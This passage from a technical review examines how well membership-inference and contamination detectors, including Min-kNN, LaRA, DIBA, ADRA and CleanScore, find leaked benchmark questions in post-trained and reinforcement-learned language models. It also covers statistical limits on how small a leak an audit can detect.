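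| Qwen, Knights and Knaves | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Qwen, SAT | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek, Knights and Knaves | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek, SAT | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

Min-kNN did best in the later tests, while Self-Critique's average AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.50. With 50 members and 50 non-members, chance moves each AUROC by about 0.06, which is too little to explain a drop in all four rows. Zhang and colleagues cut answers off after 1,024 tokens, which could matter for Self-Critique because it compares whole entropy sequences. Whatever the cause, Self-Critique's success seems to depend on details of the set-up.

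On four public reasoning models, Min-kNN's AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.76. These scores are less convincing because the members and non-members came from different sources. The 300 members were from each model's own training data, while 260 of the 300 non-members came from AIME and two other sets of very hard problems. A model may answer an easy question much the same way every time, whether or not it trained on that question. Perplexity was close to chance on the puzzles but had AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.72 here, which suggests that part of the signal came from differences between the sources.

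The studies may also understate how well likelihood-based detectors work. For seven of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the AUROCs of perplexity and Min-K% add up to within 0.04 of 1, and the results from Tao and colleagues show the same pattern. Both detectors use the same log-probabilities and usually rank texts similarly, so the evaluations may have scored one of them with its sign reversed. If that was Min-K%, its average in the tests by Zhang and colleagues would be 0.58 instead of 0.42, which is still weak but no longer worse than guessing.

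### LaRA: changes inside the model

Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, look for narrowing in a model's internal layers. A second model writes questions similar to the original and removes key information from all of them, for instance the 16 in the ducks question. LaRA then takes three measurements at each layer:

- how far the removal moves the layer's average vector, compared with the similar questions
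- how closely the direction of this move matches the average direction for the similar questions
- how much the vector varies when the auditor rewords the incomplete question, again compared with the similar questions

If removing the 16 moves the vector by 5.0, and the moves for the similar questions average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, the first measurement is (5.0 − 3.0) / 1.0 = 2. LaRA is based on the assumption that members have larger moves, more closely matched directions and less variation. It standardises each measurement against known clean questions, reverses the sign of the third and averages the results over all layers.

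Gwak and colleagues tested three public models trained with reinforcement learning. LaRA's AUROC was 0.80 on LIMR, 0.63 on Eurus and 0.54 on an Olmo 3.1 model, compared with 0.73, 0.68 and 0.49 for perplexity. On the Olmo model, every detector scored between 0.42 and 0.54.

The main test compared 30 problems from each model's training data (members) with 30 problems from AIME 2026 (non-members), and the members were easier. Before reinforcement learning, Eurus's base model solved 27% of the members at least once in five attempts, but only 3% of the non-members. For LIMR, the figures were 20% and 0%. LaRA may therefore have detected difficulty as well as membership.

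A second test used puzzles from RL-MIA, with members and non-members from the same source. LaRA's AUROC was 0.78–0.82 on LIMR and 0.62–0.72 on Eurus, so differences between sources do not seem to explain its success. The proposed mechanism is less certain. In an appendix, on LIMR, the model where LaRA worked best, members had less closely matched directions than non-members and varied more under rewording, the opposite of what the mechanism implies.

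### False alarms on questions the model never saw

All these detectors rely on training questions narrowing more than others, but reinforcement learning narrows answers to unseen questions too.

Zhang and colleagues measured the difference by counting three-word sequences of mathematical reasoning that appeared in at least half of a model's answers to the same question. At step 50, the count was 856 for training questions and 840 for unseen ones. By step 200, the counts had risen to 4,673 and 3,476. The similar counts at step 50 suggest the questions themselves did not cause the later difference. But the increase for unseen questions was 69% as large as for training questions, so most of the narrowing in the model's answers was not specific to training questions.

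Min-kNN's tolerance for rewording could add to the false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues paraphrased one model's training questions, the AUROC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. This tolerance helps auditors find reworded leaks. But if the effect of training carries over to a paraphrase, it may also carry over to an unseen question that needs the same method.

The studies differ in how well they guard against such errors. DIBA in the last row is a detector that Liu and colleagues developed.

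| Detector | Members and non-members from one source | Detector's performance before or early in reinforcement learning | Detection rate at a low false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique | Yes, in the main tests | Not reported | Not reported |
| Min-kNN | Only for the logic puzzles | Not reported | Not reported |
| LaRA | Only for the logic puzzles | Not reported | Reported at 5% |
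| DIBA | Yes | Near chance early in training | Reported at 0.1% |

Running a detector on the model from before reinforcement learning matters even when members and non-members come from one source. With 15 or 50 questions in each group, the members can be easier by chance, and a detector that responds to difficulty would then appear to work. LaRA's AUROC on LIMR was 0.80 on Knights and Knaves after both the first and second passes of training. Without a score from before training, it is unclear how much of the difference between the groups came from training.

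A detector with a moderate AUROC can also produce mostly false positives. At a 5% false-positive rate, LaRA detected 19% of members on Eurus and 46% on LIMR. If 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions had leaked, it would flag about 10 leaked questions at the Eurus rate or 23 at the LIMR rate, along with about 48 clean ones. These detection rates are themselves uncertain. A later analysis by Gwak and colleagues gave the Eurus figure a 95% interval of 3% to 44%.

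An auditor who has the model from before reinforcement learning can do better with DIBA. It samples several answers from both versions of the model and measures how often each version is right and how much their token probabilities differ. A classifier trained on known members and non-members combines these measurements. In tests by Liu and colleagues, its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.84, and it detected 7% to 15% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. In the same 1,000-question benchmark, it would flag about four to eight leaked questions and one clean one.

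These figures assume that the auditor has labelled examples of the same kind as the suspected questions, which auditors rarely have in practice. DIBA's false alarms were mostly easy questions that the model already answered well and improved on slightly, as it would after training on similar questions.

DIBA's performance also depended on how much the model had learned from a question. Its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.94 for questions where the model's success rate left room to learn, but only between 0.49 and 0.55 for questions that both versions of the model always solved. Missing the always-solved questions matters less for a benchmark score, because the model could already answer them before they leaked into reinforcement learning.

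## What a clean test result on a post-trained model shows

A test that finds no contamination is evidence of a clean model only if it would probably have found any contamination that was there. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. If the auditor's suspicion before the test is π, a negative result changes it to

π(1 − TPR) / [π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)(1 − FPR)].

In the twin experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the reference detector caught 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once, at a 1% false-positive rate. An auditor who thought contamination was 50% likely would still think it about 49% likely after a negative result (0.481 / (0.481 + 0.495)). For documents that the model had seen eight times, the detector caught 79%, so a negative result would lower the probability to about 18%. After full post-training, the detector caught 4.7% of single exposures, which still leaves the probability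 at about 49%. A negative result is nearly worthless for single exposures because they left only a faint trace, which was already hard to detect before post-training.

A positive result from the same weak test would raise the auditor's suspicion from 50% to 79%, since the test flags members almost four times as often as non-members. A test that performs at chance flags both equally often, so neither a positive nor a negative result should change the auditor's suspicion. The loss detector performed at chance after long GRPO training.

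### How small a leak an audit can find

An audit of a whole benchmark can also miss a leak because it affects few of the questions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate how small a leak an audit can find. Let α be the share of questions that leaked and m the number that the auditor tests. Let r(y) be how many times likelier an outcome y is for a leaked question than for a clean one. The separability ρ is defined by

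ρ² = E₀[(r(Y) − 1)²],

where the average runs over clean questions. It is 0 if the model behaves the same way on both kinds. For any test with false-positive rate τ, the power, meaning the chance of detecting a leak that is there, satisfies

power ≤ τ + ½ √((1 + α²ρ²)ᵐ − 1).

The proof compares a partly leaked benchmark with a clean one. For a single question, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 + α(r − 1), and its mean square on clean questions is 1 + α²ρ². For m independent questions, the mean squares multiply. Half the square root of that product minus 1 is an upper bound on how far any test's power can exceed its false-positive rate. If 5% of 1,000 questions leaked and ρ is 0.5, no test with a 5% false-positive rate can have a power above 52%.

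An auditor can't usually measure ρ, but can estimate a detector's efficacy e from questions known to be leaked or clean. Efficacy is the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the clean scores, and it is never larger than ρ. For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the number of questions needed is roughly

m ≈ (2.49 / (αe))².

The table gives the smallest detectable leak for several efficacies. The AUROCs assume normally distributed scores with equal spread.

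| Efficacy | AUROC | 100 questions | 500 questions | 1,000 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.53 | none | none | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 99% | 44% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 0.76 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 4% |

These figures apply when the auditor knows the average clean score exactly. If the auditor has to estimate it from an equal number of clean questions, the smallest detectable leak is about 1.4 times as large.

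GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. If 5.5% of them leaked, the share that Xu and colleagues found in a 2025 web crawl, a detector would need an efficacy of 1.24, or an AUROC of about 0.81, to detect the leak. If post-training halved that efficacy, the auditor would need four times as many questions as GSM8K has.

Shihab and colleagues checked the formula by training small models on half of a set of texts and then auditing mixtures in which 20% of the texts were members. In nine of the 12 combinations of model and text, a classifier given only the text could not distinguish members from non-members. In all nine, the sample size from the formula was too small, giving a power of between 1% and 74% instead of the intended 80%. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is least accurate for small samples, and the sample sizes it gave were only 14 to 72 texts.

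Simulating the audit worked better than using the formula. The simulation repeatedly drew scores from the calibration texts and ran the actual test at each sample size. The chosen size was then confirmed on held-out texts. For eight of the nine combinations, this method prescribed 30 to 120 texts and gave a power of 79% to 92%. For the ninth, the simulation found no adequate size, whereas the formula had prescribed 22 texts, which gave a power of 1%.

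An auditor of a post-trained model should copy the procedure but not the sample sizes. The tested models had seen each text four times shortly before the audit and had no post-training, so efficacy was high, between 1.7 and 3.5. Efficacy was only 0.5 to 0.6 on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, in the earlier runs that passed the checks. At that level, with 250 clean questions for comparison, no number of suspect questions would have been enough to detect a 20% leak.

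A clean result is also stronger evidence against some forms of leak than others. In another experiment, Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on SQuAD items in four forms and measured how much the gap between the scores of seen and unseen items grew, compared with a matched clean run. The gap grew by 1.01 standard deviations more for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with shuffled words. For answers alone the difference was −0.01, so a clean result from these detectors would be no evidence against a leaked answer key.

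### How often existing tests were right

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applied three dataset-level contamination tests to 25 models, most of them post-trained, whose training data they knew. Only 201 of the 335 results were correct, counting inconclusive ones as wrong. Their detailed results imply that the model had not trained on the tested data in 220 cases, so an auditor who always answered "clean" would have been right more often than the tests were.

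The most successful test, LLM Dataset Inference, computes several likelihood-based scores for the suspect texts and for texts known to be unseen. It learns how to combine the scores on one half of the texts and compares the two groups on the other half. On the Pythia base models, it detected 12 of 16 training sets and raised no false alarms on 16 unseen sets. On the post-trained models, it detected 11 of 32 training sets and wrongly flagged 9 of 50 unseen ones. At these rates, if contamination was 50% likely before the test, a negative result lowers the probability to 20% for the Pythia models but only to 44% for the post-trained ones. Post-training may not explain this difference, because the datasets also differed and some were much smaller.

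The false alarms came from unsuitable comparison texts. The test flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP, another reading-comprehension benchmark, in all three OLMo 2 models, although they had trained on neither. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the test produces a false positive when the two splits of a benchmark differ in difficulty or style.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference tries to replace unseen texts with generated ones. A small model learns to continue texts from the dataset, and its continuations serve as the non-members. The auditor then checks whether adding the suspect model's likelihoods separates real from generated text better than wording alone. With 2,000 texts, roughly the size of a benchmark, the generated text was so poor that wording alone gave AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90, and the test failed to detect any of the Pythia models' training sets. With a generator trained on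 far more text, the number of correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32, but a benchmark doesn't contain that much text.

CoDeC puts another example from the same dataset in front of each text and counts how often this lowers the text's likelihood. The added example should raise the likelihood of unfamiliar text but not of text the model was trained on. In the Pythia models, CoDeC flagged the unseen splits as readily as the training splits. OLMo 2 had trained on GSM8K's training questions, but CoDeC flagged them only in the 1-billion-parameter model and not in the two larger ones. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found GSM8K easiest to detect in the larger models. GSM8K's rigid format may explain CoDeC's result, as with ReCaLL's reversed scores.

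Zarzecki and colleagues also infer that Google's Gemma 3 models probably did not train on GSM8K's training split, because dataset inference flagged the split in Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 but not in Gemma 3. The test had detected GSM8K in all three OLMo 2 models, so this negative result is stronger evidence than the test's overall record would suggest. But Gemma 3 went through different post-training, and nobody has shown that the test would find GSM8K in a Gemma model that did train on it.

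### A probe that missed known contamination

If post-training changes a model's outputs more than its internal states, an auditor might look for contamination inside the model. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) trained a linear classifier at each layer to separate suspect questions from comparable unseen ones. It would be evidence of contamination if accuracy improved at deeper layers by more than differences in the text explain. To estimate the effect of such differences, Braun split the unseen questions into two groups that differed in surface features and ran the same classifier on them.

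Four tests on the Pythia models' pretraining data found nothing. The more revealing tests used a 1.4-billion-parameter model deliberately trained on half of the questions in PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. One version was trained on these questions 7 times and another 50 times. Braun tested both, using either the start of each question or the whole record.

One of the four results looked significant, with p = 0.0075, but it came from the model with fewer repetitions. The result also depended on the correction for surface differences, whose standard deviation across random splits was 1.31 times that of the test's null distribution. Including both sources of variation multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + 1.31²), or about 1.65. This puts the result about 1.5 standard deviations from zero instead of 2.4, and Braun reports a corrected p of 0.0745.

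The probe found no confirmed contamination in models trained on the questions up to 50 times, so a clean result on an unknown model would be very weak evidence that the model is uncontaminated. Post-training would make a clean result even harder to interpret, since Braun notes that post-training shifts the model's internal representations and that chat markers add a large constant component.

### What makes a clean result more convincing

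Testing an earlier checkpoint avoids any effect that later training had on the evidence. The base model is the natural choice for detecting a leak in pretraining, but detecting a leak in SFT requires the checkpoint from after SFT and before reinforcement learning. Developers rarely publish that checkpoint, and Wang and colleagues call for its release in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. A clean result on the base model doesn't rule out contamination in the assistant, because the benchmark may have leaked during post-training.

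Using a reference model with the same post-training cancels most of the change that post-training causes in the model's confidence, as in the twin experiment. Testing a collection of questions together averages out random variation, including any that post-training adds. It does not remove a systematic difference between the suspect questions and the comparison questions, as the false alarms on MMLU and DROP show.

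Auditors can use known non-members to set the threshold for the post-trained model itself and, with a correction such as CalibDCD by Yang and colleagues, to reduce confident false positives. Braun recommends that benchmark makers hold back a random part of their questions at release, because random selection makes the held-back and released questions comparable.

Some auditors only want to know which questions they can still use. *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several detectors to filter a benchmark and keeps the share of leaked questions among those retained below a limit the user sets. This controls the error that matters for a clean result, which is passing leaked questions as clean.

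Further training can also draw out evidence that the model's outputs don't normally show. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADRA, a method that gives the model the start of a text and rewards continuations that resemble the real ending. If a continuation contains 12 of the 20 different words in the ending, one version of the reward is 0.6. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already writes sometimes, so it should bring out the endings of texts from the original training data more easily than those of other texts. After this further training, the auditor samples new continuations, and the texts that the model reconstructs best are the most likely to have been in the original training data.

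A reward that is too direct would also teach the model the endings of texts it had not been trained on. ADRA therefore compares each continuation with the true ending and several endings from other texts, and rewards the closest match. ADRA+ gives the true ending more weight if a likelihood-based detector has already flagged the text as possible training data. In an experiment on AIME problems, the AUROC rose during reinforcement learning but fell when Yin and colleagues used SFT instead.

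The table compares ADRA+ with two likelihood-based detectors and with a method that scores continuations from the untrained model. The reference model was a Llama base model. Aya and WildChat are parts of the Tülu 3 SFT data.

| Data from SFT | ADRA+ | Continuations without training | Reference | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | 0.705 | 0.595 | 0.703 | 0.602 |
| AIME problems | 0.859 | 0.727 | 0.678 | 0.783 |
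| Aya | 0.665 | 0.613 | 0.680 | 0.567 |
| WildChat | 0.656 | 0.569 | 0.662 | 0.643 |

Of the four sets, ADRA+ clearly beat the reference detector only on AIME, where the members date from 2021 to 2024 and the non-members from 2025, so differences between the years may have contributed. On the other three, the reference detector, which subtracts a base model's score, did equally well with far less compute. ADRA+ had a clearer advantage on paraphrased olympiad problems, scoring 0.685 against 0.601. The contaminated SFT was the last training stage in the AIME and olympiad experiments, so it remains unknown whether ADRA can recover evidence that later reinforcement learning has hidden.

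These methods need very different access:

| Method | What the auditor needs | Outside audit of a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Token probabilities from that checkpoint | Impossible unless the developer provides it |
| Reference with the same post-training | The training data and recipe, and the computing power to repeat them | Impossible |
| Collection of questions | Scores for many comparable questions | Possible, but often only with scores based on answers |
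| Known non-members | Unpublished questions of the same kind | Possible |
| Active reconstruction | The weights, and computing power for reinforcement learning | Impossible |
| Probe of internal activations | The weights | Impossible |

Outside auditors also can't estimate a detector's power on most closed models. Shihab and colleagues point out that these auditors usually have no questions that the model is known to have seen.

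### Closed models

An auditor of a closed model can still compare the model's accuracy on different versions of a question. This avoids the problem of altered confidence because it measures score inflation directly. *ConStat* (2024) defines contamination as performance that does not carry over to rephrased questions, new questions of the same kind or other benchmarks for the same task.

*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) compares each public question with two private rewrites that keep its numbers, facts and answer. If a model solves the original ducks question but only one of the two rewrites, the difference for that question is 0.5. A set of never-published questions, rewritten in the same way, shows how much rewriting alone affects accuracy. *CleanScore* audits five open models on 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, and finds no advantage on the public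 originals that points to contamination.

The researchers then tested how much their audit would miss by fine-tuning four models on the public wording of 100 questions, repeating the training with four random seeds. Compared with questions that had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. The audit measures only the difference between these two gains, about 6 points, so it missed roughly 76% of the effect (95% interval: 50% to 113%).

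For four of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, the audit ruled out an advantage of more than about five points from the public wording. If only 24% of the inflation shows up as such an advantage, as in the fine-tuned models, the total inflation could still be as high as about 21 points. Comparing the public questions with entirely new ones would capture more of the inflation but could not distinguish a leak from legitimate practice on similar problems.
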